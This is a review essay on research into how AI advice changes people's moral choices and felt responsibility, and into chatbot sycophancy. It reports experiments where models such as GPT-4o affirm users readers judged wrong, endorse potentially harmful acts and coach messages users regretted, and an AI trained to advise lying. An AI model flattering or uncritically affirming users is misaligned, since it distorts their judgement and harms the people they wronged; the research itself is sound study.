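Advice may also make decisions feel less burdensome. Leib and colleagues cite Harvey and Fischer's *Taking Advice* (1997) for the idea that advice can make people feel they share responsibility with the adviser. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) describes research on televised competitions in which contestants gave other people's recommendations more weight than their own judgement. They probably felt some pressure not to ignore the advice, but they may also have wanted someone to share the blame if their choice went wrong in public.

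Aschauer and colleagues (2023) found that managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred human advisers to machines. This makes sense if managers expect to be questioned later, because a consultant can defend the recommendation in person. But people might still feel less responsible after a machine advises them, even if they wouldn't choose a machine in order to share responsibility.

### Advice to lie about a die roll

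In the die-rolling experiment, Leib and colleagues first asked 367 people to write at least 50 words of advice for somebody who would later roll a die in private and report the number for money. Some writers could earn £3 if their reader reported honestly, and others if the reader reported a six. The researchers then used these texts to train GPT-J, an early open-source language model, to write similar advice. They screened the human and AI texts for clarity and kept 20 of each kind. One of the AI texts in favour of honesty warned that cheating would make the reader feel guilty.

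Next, 1,817 other participants rolled a die and reported the result. They could earn 50p for each point they reported, from 50p for a one to £3 for a six. Nobody else saw the roll, so the researchers could not identify individual liars, but honest reports would average 3.5 and about 16.7% of them would be sixes. One group received no advice. The other eight groups read advice that favoured either honesty or lying and came from either a person or the AI. Four of these groups knew the source, and the other four knew only that a person and the AI were equally likely to be the source.

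These are the results for the groups who did not know the source, alongside the group without advice:

| Advice | Average report | Reported a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 20.7% |
| AI advice to be honest | 4.00 | 21.9% |
| Human advice to be honest | 3.92 | 19.3% |
| AI advice to lie | 4.59 | 32.4% |
| Human advice to lie | 4.58 | 38.9% |

Some people lied without any encouragement. Advice to lie increased lying, but advice to be honest did not reduce it. Telling people the source of the advice made no difference. People who knew that an AI had written the advice to lie reported an average of 4.61. Those who weren't told the source could not identify it, guessing correctly 49.9% of the time.

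*The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version of the experiment, which found a similar pattern with 1,572 participants and an older model, GPT-2. In that version, people played in pairs and earned money only if both reported the same number. First players reported 4.99 on average after AI advice to lie, compared with 4.22 without advice. The researchers concluded that AI advisers "can serve as scapegoats" for some of the moral blame.

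That conclusion goes further than the paper's results, which concern die reports and guesses about who wrote the advice. Feeling less responsible may well lead people to lie more, but the advice may also have this effect by making lying seem normal. In the paired game, they could even tell themselves that reporting a high number would help their partner.

### Did the liars feel less responsible?

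In the later experiment, participants did rate responsibility, on the split scale from 0 (all mine) to 100 (all the adviser's). Those who knew their adviser was an AI averaged 28.27 and those with a human adviser averaged 26.94, not a reliable difference. The study has no ratings from participants who received no advice, so it cannot show that advice lowered anyone's sense of responsibility.

Advice to lie changed people's behaviour, while advice to be honest did not. If people lied more because they had passed responsibility to the adviser, those who read advice to lie should have given the adviser a larger share of it than those who read advice to be honest. Among people who read AI advice without knowing its source, the average share given to the adviser was 26.37 after advice to lie and 24.02 after advice to be honest, which is not a reliable difference. How each person divided responsibility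 also did not predict the number they reported.

Participants' beliefs about lying were a better predictor of the numbers they reported. Those who thought over-reporting was more justifiable or more common reported higher numbers. Advice to lie also strengthened both beliefs, and in the groups that knew the source, it raised the average rating of how justifiable over-reporting was from 28 to 41 out of 100, and of how common it was from 67 to 76. So the advice seems to have worked mainly by making the lie look acceptable. But participants answered these questions after reporting their roll, and some may have decided that lying was acceptable because they had just done it.

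For guilt there was a comparison group. These averages combine AI and human advice:

| Advice | Average guilt (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.19 |
| Advice to be honest | 4.05 |
| Advice to lie | 11.14 |

Advice to lie did not reduce average guilt, and may have increased it slightly. But participants who received this advice lied more than twice as much as those who received none, while their guilt was only about a third higher. Their reports were 1.09 above the honest average, compared with 0.48 for people without advice. Perhaps the advice made people feel less guilty about each lie, or perhaps the people it persuaded would not have felt very guilty anyway.

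The low guilt after advice to be honest is harder to explain, because these participants lied about as much as people without advice. Some honest participants may have been pleased that the advice agreed with them, and some liars may not have wanted to admit guilt after ignoring an explicit appeal to their honesty.

Leib and colleagues also tested 793 people on advice from writers whose pay rose with the number the reader reported, or from an AI trained on such advice. Not all of this advice recommended lying. Average reports again rose, to between 4.25 and 4.57, but average guilt was between 7.0 and 9.6, no different from the group without advice. These results fit the idea that advice can increase lying without a matching increase in guilt, but they don't show whether people felt less responsible or saw less wrong in what they did.

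All these guilt ratings are very low. The most that anyone could gain by lying was £2.50, only one participant in ten received any winnings from the roll, and the money came from a research budget. Ruth's silence harms a colleague she knows, so she may feel much more guilt that advice could relieve.

### Pushing a stranger off a bridge

The stakes in moral dilemmas are higher but imaginary. In the "bridge" dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone kills a stranger by pushing him off a bridge into its path. Most people think pushing him is wrong.

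Krügel and colleagues showed this dilemma to people in the United States in May 2023, together with a short answer that ChatGPT had given the previous December to a question about sacrificing one person to save five. Some participants read an answer in favour of the sacrifice and some read one against. The researchers attributed the answer either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor", and either kept ChatGPT's reasons or deleted them. They analysed the judgements of the 1,269 people who could afterwards identify their adviser and what it had recommended. The table gives the percentage who thought it right to push the stranger:

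| Named adviser and advice | With reasons | Without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for pushing | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT, against pushing | 27% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, for pushing | 75% | 78% |
| Moral adviser, against pushing | 18% | 19% |

Participants' choices depended heavily on which option the advice recommended, but hardly at all on whether it gave reasons. Participants found advice with reasons more plausible but were no more likely to follow it. They also thought ChatGPT had less moral authority than the moral adviser, but followed both to about the same extent.

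If neither the reasons nor the adviser's authority explains the effect, people may follow advice because it gives them an easy way out of a moral dilemma, as Krügel and colleagues suggest. Both options are bad and unpleasant to think about, and any recommendation lets people stop thinking about them. On this account, people justify their choice afterwards. As evidence, the researchers point out that participants who followed advice from ChatGPT rated it as more plausible than participants who followed the same advice from the moral adviser. Participants knew that ChatGPT had little moral authority, so they may have justified following it by telling themselves that it had made a good point.

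The evidence for this last step is indirect. The comparison includes only people who followed the advice, and they may already have found it convincing. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it shows that opposite advice produces very different judgements, but not how far each kind moved people from what they would have thought alone.

"Escape" could also mean avoiding the effort of thinking, the distress of choosing between two deaths, or responsibility for the result. The researchers asked about plausibility and authority but not about responsibility or guilt. Participants also judged what would be right rather than deciding to push anyone, so they had no act of their own to feel responsible for.

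### A comparison with people who had no advice

Wolff comes closest to testing felt responsibility directly. The dissertation includes two experiments in which participants received AI advice, human advice or no advice. They also rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from 1 to 7.

The first experiment had 1,168 participants, mostly students at a German university, and nine dilemmas. Some were conflicts over life and death, such as whether to sacrifice a passenger in an overcrowded lifeboat. The easiest were non-moral choices, such as whether to take a train or a bus. ChatGPT wrote all the advice, which included brief reasons. Half of it was utilitarian, recommending the option with the best overall result, and half was deontological, recommending that people follow a moral rule even at some cost. Wolff told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that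 the same advice came from a human moral expert.

The second experiment, with 754 participants, used 20 everyday conflicts between helping someone and looking after oneself. The human advice supposedly reflected what most people in a survey had chosen. Wolff reports the effects as regression coefficients, which translate into these probabilities for an average participant and dilemma:

| Advice | Chose the rule-based option (experiment 1) | Chose the selfish option (experiment 2) |
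|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 37% |
| AI advice for that option | 56% | 50% |
| Human advice for that option | 57% | 47% |
| AI advice against it | 42% | 31% |
| Human advice against it | 44% | 27% |

Advice changed choices in both experiments, though utilitarian advice had no detectable effect in the first. Wolff suggests that giving reasons for sacrificing someone may have drawn attention to how unpleasant the sacrifice was. This remains a guess, because all the advice in the first experiment came with reasons. In the bridge experiment, the reasons made little difference.

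The effects on felt responsibility were much weaker. Across all dilemmas in the first experiment, the difference between people with and without advice fell just short of statistical significance (p = .068). The difference was significant in the easy dilemmas (p = .017), where Wolff concludes that advice lowered felt responsibility. The harder dilemmas, which included all the moral ones, showed no significant difference.

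Even the direction of the effect is unclear. The coefficient for the easy dilemmas is positive, which should mean that advised people felt more responsible, yet Wolff describes it as a decrease. The scale was most likely reversed in the data, so that low numbers meant high responsibility. Otherwise, the predicted ratings, which are mostly between 2 and 3 out of 7, would be strangely low for people who had just decided who should live. If the scale was reversed, advice lowered felt responsibility by 0.38 points in the easy dilemmas.

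This result is weak support for a general effect on moral responsibility because it concerns choices such as how to travel, which carry little moral responsibility. Wolff also ran four tests, one on all the dilemmas together and one at each of three levels of difficulty, without correcting for multiple tests. With a standard correction, the result for easy dilemmas would no longer be significant.

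In the second experiment, advice moved people towards both selfish and unselfish choices but had no detectable effect on felt responsibility (p = .562). This is the clearest case of advice changing choices while felt responsibility apparently stayed the same. The measurement is open to some doubt, because Wolff mentions ratings of ease, certainty and helpfulness when describing the procedure, but not responsibility.

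If advice offers people an escape from a dilemma, they should rate the decision as easier. In Wolff's first experiment, they apparently did so for the most difficult dilemmas, although the evidence was borderline (p = .046) and depends on the same reading of a reversed scale. In the second experiment, advice made no difference to ease. Advice may therefore make a very difficult decision a little easier, but there is little sign that it lets people escape responsibility.

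### When an AI disagrees

People may also change their answer because they feel uncomfortable disagreeing. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people hear others give the same strange answer before giving their own. They asked 165 people in Russia about 18 moral dilemmas. One group answered on a video call with six actors who pretended to be participants. Two other groups heard a robotic voice that they believed was an independent AI system, though a researcher was playing recordings. One of these groups heard only an answer, while the other also heard a sentence or two of moral reasoning. A control group answered without hearing anyone else.

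Venerina and colleagues report that an AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as a human majority did, and more than an AI that gave none. This conflicts with the bridge experiment, where reasons made no difference. The AI voice gave answers that most people would find wrong, so its listeners may have needed more persuading. But the results are hard to interpret because of how the researchers measured conformity. They scored people by how close they came to a "predicted" answer, but took the predicted answers from the control group, which the AI's scripted answers were supposed to contradict. Someone who ignored the AI and answered like the control group would therefore have been scored as conforming, when they should have counted as independent.

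Participants said their answer aloud and also entered it privately on a form. In the group with human actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from the private ones. In the groups with an AI, 2.6% did when the AI gave reasons and 0.8% when it didn't. Many people evidently agreed with the humans just to avoid standing out, and hardly anyone did so with the AI. One person who heard the AI without reasons explained, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

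The researchers interviewed 20 people from each experimental group and asked whether the final answers felt like their own, but they did not measure responsibility or guilt. One participant who had heard the AI's reasons acknowledged "something of a hint" but added, "I felt that the authorship was mine". The AI had made a position clearer, and the participant believed that position was correct. This resembles engaged followership, in which people accept an act as their own because they think it is right. However, the interviews are only illustrations, and people may prefer to describe themselves as independent.

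The study offers little support for the idea that advice spares people the discomfort of a moral choice. People's mood worsened by a similar amount during the task in every group, including the control group. Mental effort was also similar whether the advice came from humans, the AI alone or the AI with reasons. A reduction in discomfort should have shown up in these results, unless advice that people find wrong creates as much discomfort as it removes.

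### Advisers who share people's values

Outside the laboratory, people choose whom to ask for advice and could pick an adviser who will tell them what they want to hear. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) examined which AI advisers people prefer. The 121 participants each completed a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. The researchers based the replies on each person's questionnaire answers.

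In one example, someone who valued kindness more than achievement had to choose between going to a friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. One adviser recommended the party because being there would show care for the friend. Another recommended it because going would be good for the person's reputation. The third appealed to kindness, as the first had, but recommended staying at home because this would help the person sustain the friendship without becoming overstretched.

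When asked which adviser they would consult about a similar decision, participants picked the one who matched their values but not the expected decision in 40% of cases, the one who matched both in 31%, and the one who matched only the decision in 29%. This suggests that people do not simply look for permission to do what they already prefer. But the researchers inferred the expected decision from the questionnaire and did not ask participants what they would have done. Someone who values kindness might still want to skip the party, and the adviser who matched only their values gave them a kind-sounding reason to do so.

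The preference also weakened when participants imagined using the advisers for new tasks. They rejected all three advisers in 12% of cases when they only wanted advice and in 38% when the AI would act for them. They might have been reluctant to give up control because they wanted to remain responsible, but they might also have doubted that the AI would do the job well.

Park and colleagues measured which adviser people chose, so their study does not show how advice affects people's sense of responsibility. Still, advice like their third adviser's could change people's decisions without making them feel less responsible for them. If a chatbot persuaded Ruth that silence was a kindness to her colleagues, she would think she had acted on her own values.

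### From a changed choice to a changed feeling

AI advice can change what people do without making them feel less responsible for it. Ruth might follow the chatbot's advice to keep quiet because it persuades her that silence is right or makes silence seem normal. Or she might have been undecided and let the recommendation settle the matter, as she might with a coin toss. A loss of felt responsibility explains her choice only if she keeps quiet because she expects the chatbot to share the blame.

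The die-rolling results suggest that advice works by persuading people and making lying seem normal. Advice to lie changed both behaviour and beliefs about lying, but people gave the adviser about the same share of responsibility as they did after advice that had no effect. Wolff's everyday dilemmas fit this explanation, since advice changed choices without a detectable change in how responsible people felt.

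These findings don't rule out an effect among the people whom advice actually moved, who may be a small minority. In Wolff's first experiment, participants with an AI adviser followed it 54.8% of the time. Because chance determined which option the adviser recommended, people who ignored it completely would still have agreed with it half the time. Suppose a proportion s of decisions depended on the advice, and nobody deliberately did the opposite of what it recommended. Then:

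share of advice followed = s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.5 + s/2

When the left side is 0.548, s is 0.096, so the advice determined only about one decision in ten. If people felt one point less responsible for those decisions and equally responsible for the rest, the average would fall by about 0.1 on a seven-point scale, which an experiment could easily fail to detect.

Most people who followed the advice would have made the same choice anyway, so comparing them with people who rejected it would not isolate the advice's effect. A better method is to have people decide, give them advice and let them decide again. Wolff did this in a later experiment and found that people changed their minds considerably more often when the advice opposed their original choice. Researchers could ask people who switched how responsible they feel, and compare their answers with those of people who switched after reconsidering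 without advice. But deciding first might itself affect how responsible people feel, because they would know they had changed their minds after hearing from an AI.

People could also feel less responsible without changing their behaviour. If Ruth had already decided to keep quiet and the chatbot then recommended it, she might feel that the decision was no longer hers alone. Counting choices would not reveal this. Such advice is close to affirmation, which researchers have studied in separate experiments.

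The age of the AI systems also matters. Leib and colleagues used GPT-J, which was already a weak model at the time, and the participants in Wolff's first two experiments read short texts prepared in advance. A model from 2026 can ask Ruth about Owen, answer her objections and return to the subject the next day. This could make her feel that she and the model decided together, or help her reach a view that feels entirely her own. Park and colleagues used a recent model, GPT-5.5, to prepare their materials, but they had no group without advice and did not ask about responsibility.

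### Influence that people don't notice

People can pass responsibility to an adviser only for the influence they recognise. Venerina and colleagues describe an experiment by Krügel and colleagues (2023) in which people followed ChatGPT's moral advice but underestimated how much it had affected them. Of the participants who knew that ChatGPT had recommended the sacrifice in the bridge dilemma, 63% thought it right to push the stranger, compared with 25% of those who knew that it had advised against the sacrifice.

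The size of this gap shows how wrong people can be about themselves. Participants read randomly assigned advice, so the two groups should have been similar beforehand. This means that at least about 38 in every 100 people would have answered differently if they had received the opposite advice. No individual can see this, because each person receives only one recommendation and remembers only one line of thought. Someone persuaded by a good argument for pushing the stranger may feel that they would have reached the same conclusion without it.

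People who believe AI advice did not change their choice have little reason to feel less responsible for it. Underestimating the advice's influence could explain why choices change while felt responsibility stays the same. It would also make responsibility ratings a poor way to detect influence. Researchers could test this explanation by asking people how responsible they feel and what they would have done without advice. If it is right, felt responsibility should be lower mainly among those who think the advice changed their mind. That pattern might not appear, because people can partly blame an adviser even when they think its advice made no difference.

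Feeling fully responsible is not necessarily a mistake either. Ruth would still be to blame for staying silent, even if a chatbot's advice persuaded her to, as long as she understood what she was doing and could have confessed. Her mistake would be to overlook the advice as a cause of her choice, which could make her less careful the next time she asks. Warning people how strongly chatbots influence moral judgements might help them resist, but it might also give them an excuse. If Ruth learns that the advice probably changed her mind, she may begin to think the silence was partly the chatbot's doing.

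Ruth's account could change again if Owen finds out. When nobody is accusing her, she may like to think she made up her own mind. Once she has to explain herself, she has a reason to say the chatbot told her to do it, and she may come to believe it. These experiments didn't test that situation, because participants answered soon after choosing and nobody they had harmed was asking them why.

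## What happens when AI tells people they were right

If Ruth keeps quiet for a week and then asks the chatbot whether she was wrong, a reassuring answer can't explain her silence up to that point, but it could affect whether she ever tells Owen. Researchers who study affirmation therefore look mainly at how people judge what they have already done and whether they intend to put it right.

### How often chatbots side with the user

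Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 language models approved of what users had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the tests ran from March to August 2025. The measure, called the action endorsement rate, counts only replies that take a clear position:

endorsement rate = approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies)

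GPT-4o sorted the replies into categories. When two people checked a sample, they agreed 84% of the time on whether a clear reply approved or disapproved, but they often disagreed about which replies were neutral and which implicitly approved. The researchers therefore left both kinds out of the rate.

| Material | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 87% | 39% |
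| 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom readers judged to be in the wrong | 51% | 0% |
| 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts | 47% | no comparison |

Cheng and colleagues summarise these results as AI affirming users 49% more often than humans did on average, where the 49% is a difference in percentage points. On the advice requests, the models affirmed users more than twice as often as humans did.

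The Reddit posts came from a forum called "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was in the wrong. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. The top human reply was that the park had no bins because visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply supported the poster: "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable".

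The advice requests are the best evidence that the models tend to side with the user, though most replies to them took no clear position. Across all replies, the models explicitly approved about twice as often as humans did (about 25% of cases versus about 12%), a smaller gap than among replies that took a clear position.

The 51% is harder to interpret. The researchers chose only posts whose writers had been condemned by readers, so the human approval rate had to be zero and any error by a model counted as approval. The models also had to choose between two verdicts, so choosing at random would have produced a rate of about 50%. When the models could answer freely, the rate was 56%. To show a bias towards the user, researchers would also need to know how often the models condemned people whom readers had cleared.

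The harmful statements were single sentences from a Reddit advice forum. In one, the writer considered copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work for a university. The models' approval rates ranged from 22% to 71%, so a high rate is not inevitable.

An endorsement rate also doesn't measure the manner of a reply. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had people read conversations and rate the chatbot. The ratings fell into three groups, which the researchers called uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. People also tended to see the more sycophantic chatbots as more empathetic. But the resulting eight-item questionnaire doesn't ask whether the user deserved the agreement, so a chatbot that rightly supported someone who had behaved well could still score highly for uncritical agreement.

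These percentages describe the chatbots of 2025, and companies have released several generations of models since then. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that sycophantic behaviour has declined across model generations but not disappeared, though it gives no figures. A lower endorsement rate could also be misleading, because someone who mentions a plan and hears no objection may take that as approval. GPT-5 took a clear position on only 8% of the harmful statements.

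### Three experiments on being told you are right

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with participants in the United States to test how affirming replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum. In one, a man tells his parents and siblings at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage, and his sister-in-law is very upset when she finds out. Reddit readers had condemned him, but GPT-4o had not. Some participants read an affirming reply, which said that he had been thoughtful and should not feel guilty. Others read a critical reply, which called his actions insensitive.

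In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat some participants' actions as justified and others' as unjustified.

All participants then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends. The table shows how the ratings of people who received affirmation differed from those of people who received criticism:

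| Experiment | Participants | Being in the right | Intention to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone | 804 | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.45 points lower (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | 801 | 1.53 points higher (43%) | 1.03 points lower (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 1.04 points higher (25%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

A percentage change on a 1-to-7 scale has no natural meaning, so the points are easier to interpret. In the live chat, people with the affirming AI rated themselves at about 5.2 on average, and people with the critical AI at about 4.2. The midpoint is 4, so even after eight rounds with an AI that treated their behavior as unacceptable, participants on average still rated themselves as slightly in the right.

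The effects were smaller for real conflicts than for imagined ones. People who lived through a conflict have more information about it than any chatbot does, and they have usually made up their minds already. They could also argue with the chatbot in the live chat.

Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. In the imagined conflicts, participants were asked to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, so their letters might mostly restate their ratings. Apologising to an imaginary person also has no real consequences. The article mentions letters only for the imagined conflicts, whereas Fortune described letters about real ones.

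The first experiment also varied the tone, with some replies sounding like a close friend and others neutral and machine-like, but this made no detectable difference to either rating. A chatbot could therefore be warm without being more persuasive, and a colder style would not solve the problem. This is encouraging, given the link Rehani and colleagues found between sycophancy and perceived empathy, because it suggests that a chatbot can disagree kindly.

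In the second experiment, some participants believed a person had written the reply and others believed an AI had. Those who believed it came from a person trusted the source more and thought the reply was better, but the reply influenced both groups about equally. A friend who gave Ruth the same reassurance might therefore affect her just as much. The chatbot is dangerous because it approves more readily than most people would and is available at any hour.

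People rated the affirming AI's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to use it again. They showed little sign of noticing its bias. In their written comments, 7% of people with the affirming AI described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of people with the critical AI. In the second experiment, affirmation had a stronger effect on participants who thought the reply was objective.

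Nobody asked participants how responsible they felt, so affirmation may not have changed their sense that the choice was theirs. Ruth could accept that the silence was entirely her decision, believe the chatbot when it says the decision was reasonable, and conclude that she has nothing to apologise for. She would then be less inclined to make amends, even though she had not shifted any responsibility to the chatbot.

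In all three experiments, the rating for being in the right rose more than the rating for making amends fell. Some participants may still have been willing to make amends just to keep the peace.

### Affirmation or criticism?

None of the three experiments had a neutral condition. In the live chat, the critical AI had instructions to see the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference between the groups therefore combines the effects of affirmation and fairly harsh criticism.

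Participants gave their ratings only after the chat, so we can't tell from the published results how much of the difference came from affirmation and how much from criticism. If people in the live chat would have rated themselves at 5.0 without talking to an AI, affirmation raised the rating by only about 0.2 points and criticism lowered it by about 0.8. If they would have rated themselves at 4.4, most of the difference came from affirmation.

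Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. This is a problem because someone who confesses to a chatbot and hears no criticism may feel reassured. A comparison group that never talked to an AI would have avoided it.

The affirming AI was also the more realistic of the two. When Cheng and colleagues gave the same conversations to the ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5, both affirmed users about as often as the affirming AI had. The live chat therefore compared something like a normal 2025 chatbot with an unusually critical one. That comparison helps predict what would happen if companies made their chatbots much more critical, but it doesn't show whether Ruth would feel differently if she had never asked an AI.

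It is also unclear which group judged itself more accurately. In the imagined conflicts, readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong. For the live chat, the researchers looked for cases in which either side might have a good argument, such as going to a former partner's art show without telling a current partner. Some participants may have done nothing wrong, and the critical AI may have talked them into apologies they didn't owe.

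### Does affirmation make people forget the other person?

Cheng and colleagues suggest that affirming replies work by focusing people on themselves. In the live chat, the affirming AI mentioned the other person less often than the critical one did, and fewer than 10% of its replies discussed how that person might see things. If Ruth's chatbot talks only about her stress, she may not think about Owen's meeting with the manager.

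The researchers offer this as a possibility, but they didn't test whether the people who heard less about the other person were the ones who became less willing to apologise. An AI told to find fault also has to mention the person who was wronged, so the difference between the replies may be a by-product of the instructions.

A later experiment counts against the idea. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared an affirming AI with a neutral one. They made the neutral AI by having a second model delete validating language from its replies. They asked 1,099 people about conflicts after a single conversation. People with the affirming AI did not blame the other person more and were no less likely to consider that person's perspective.

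Perhaps affirmation does little to people who already see a conflict from their own side, while criticism makes them think about the other person. If so, criticism would account for much of the gap in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. But people who blame someone else less don't necessarily blame themselves more. Ruth could think that Owen did nothing wrong and still believe that her silence was justified. An experiment with a neutral AI would therefore also need to ask how people judge themselves.

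Affirmation might also affect how people act later. Psychologists use the term moral credentials for the feeling of having already shown that one is a good person, which can make a later questionable act seem more acceptable. Cheng and colleagues cite Monin and Miller's *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice* (2001) when they suggest that unwarranted affirmation could give people moral credentials they haven't earned. If a chatbot tells Ruth that she is a conscientious colleague who made an understandable mistake, she may find it easier to hide her next mistake. The experiments can't show whether this happens, because participants judged only the act that the AI had approved and never faced a second choice.

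### Three weeks of affirmation

People who confide in chatbots often do so repeatedly. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore assigned 1,364 people in the United States to talk to an affirming, neutral or challenging AI for three weeks, or to use no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone.

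People who used the affirming AI felt more understood by it, felt better after the conversations and were more inclined to act on its advice than people who used the neutral one. By the end, they were almost as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent as much time with other people.

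Affirmation did not make people more certain of their views than the neutral AI did, nor did it lead them to rate themselves more favourably against the average person. It also had no detectable effect on intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one might be mistaken. These measures would probably change if repeated affirmation steadily convinced people that they could do no wrong. But they assess general traits, and someone can remain modest overall while feeling fully justified in one quarrel. The researchers did not measure responsibility or guilt.

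Affirmation could still affect responsibility by changing whom people talk to. In a separate experiment with 592 participants, people who had just discussed a problem with the affirming AI felt more strongly that they had talked it through enough than people who had used the neutral AI. They also expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. Both effects were small, about a quarter and a fifth of a standard deviation respectively. If Ruth feels the matter is settled, she may never mention it to the friend who would have asked what happened to Owen.

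Letting people choose among chatbots may not steer them away from affirming ones. When 500 people tried three unlabeled chatbot styles, 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the affirming one, mainly because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. People who preferred the challenging style were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

### Do warnings help?

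If people don't notice that a chatbot is biased in their favour, it might help to tell them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tried this with 2,610 people, who each discussed a real conflict with an affirming AI. Some saw no label. For the rest, a banner above the chat gave one of three messages:

- The chatbot is an AI and not a human.
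- The chatbot is an AI and may agree with users even when they are wrong.
- The chatbot may agree with users even when they are wrong, and this has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But the warnings didn't reliably change how right people thought they were, or how willing they were to make amends.

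The warnings' effects on perceptions and influence differ less than the paper's title suggests. The stronger warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, and lowered people's belief that they were in the right by a similar 0.08 and 0.09, which was not. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 would be too small to matter, but the results for being in the right are compatible with effects of up to about 0.20. The evidence against a meaningful effect is stronger for making amends, where the most severe warning had almost no effect and the results rule out an improvement of 0.15.

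The warnings had small effects at best on both perceptions and judgements. One explanation the researchers offer is that people still felt understood and cared for despite the banner. They cite earlier research in which flattery influenced people who recognised it as insincere. People may also have thought the warning applied to other users. Ruth could read that chatbots often agree with people who are wrong and still think this one is right about her.

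### Regret in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. No experimenter had assigned these people a conflict or told Claude which side to take. Another AI model classified the conversations so that the researchers didn't have to see them. It looked for ways Claude might distort a person's beliefs about reality, their value judgements or their actions.

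Anthropic's study of Claude conversations mostly measures the potential for harm. If someone repeatedly asks Claude whether they are a good person and Claude answers with confidence, the conversation counts as having the potential to distort a value judgement, even though the answer may be right or the user may ignore it. According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 in 2,100 conversations had severe potential to distort value judgements, and about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs. Milder cases were much more common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions.

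In the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements, users almost always asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong" and "who is right", and they seldom disagreed with the answer. Claude sometimes divided the blame between people in percentages after hearing from only one of them. These users chose to ask, whereas in the experiments researchers decided who would hear approval. People who already want to feel justified may be the most likely to ask, and may keep asking until they get the answer they want.

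In about 1 in 5,600 conversations, the researchers also found signs that people had acted on a conversation with Claude and regretted it, mostly after sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. The published examples come from a summary of about 50 cases, and their wording is illustrative to protect users' privacy.

The users who expressed regret in this summary assigned responsibility differently. Someone who says they should have listened to their intuition accepts that the decision was theirs. Someone who says "You made me do stupid things" puts at least part of the blame on Claude, and "it wasn't me" comes close to disowning the message. So some people displace responsibility onto a chatbot once things go badly. The numbers can't show how common this is, because most people who regret a message probably don't return to the same conversation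 to complain. These users had also let Claude choose their words, which goes beyond asking for approval.

There is less evidence of regret after affirmation alone. The researchers found no clear case in this sample of someone adopting a distorted value judgement, but they could only have detected one if the user had recognised it and said so. When Claude confirmed false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, people mostly kept believing them even after acting on them. People who remain convinced have nothing to regret, so this kind of data would mostly miss the cases where affirmation worked well.

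Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than to other conversations. Anthropic reports that approval fell below the usual level when people appeared to have acted on the AI's value judgement or script in a way that went against their own values. A company that trains its models on immediate reactions will therefore tend to reward affirmation before its consequences are known.

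### People who blame themselves too much

Some people ask "was I wrong?" because they feel responsible for things they could not control, or for harm that somebody else did to them, not because they want an excuse. If a woman blames herself for her partner's violence, a chatbot that tells her it was not her fault is correct, and she ought to feel less responsible.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users found ChatGPT's constant agreement irritating or harmful. But others, particularly people who had experienced trauma, had low self-esteem or lacked supportive friends, described it as valuable. They wrote that ChatGPT had helped them recognise abuse, cope with self-criticism or get through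 a crisis, and some believed it had saved their lives.

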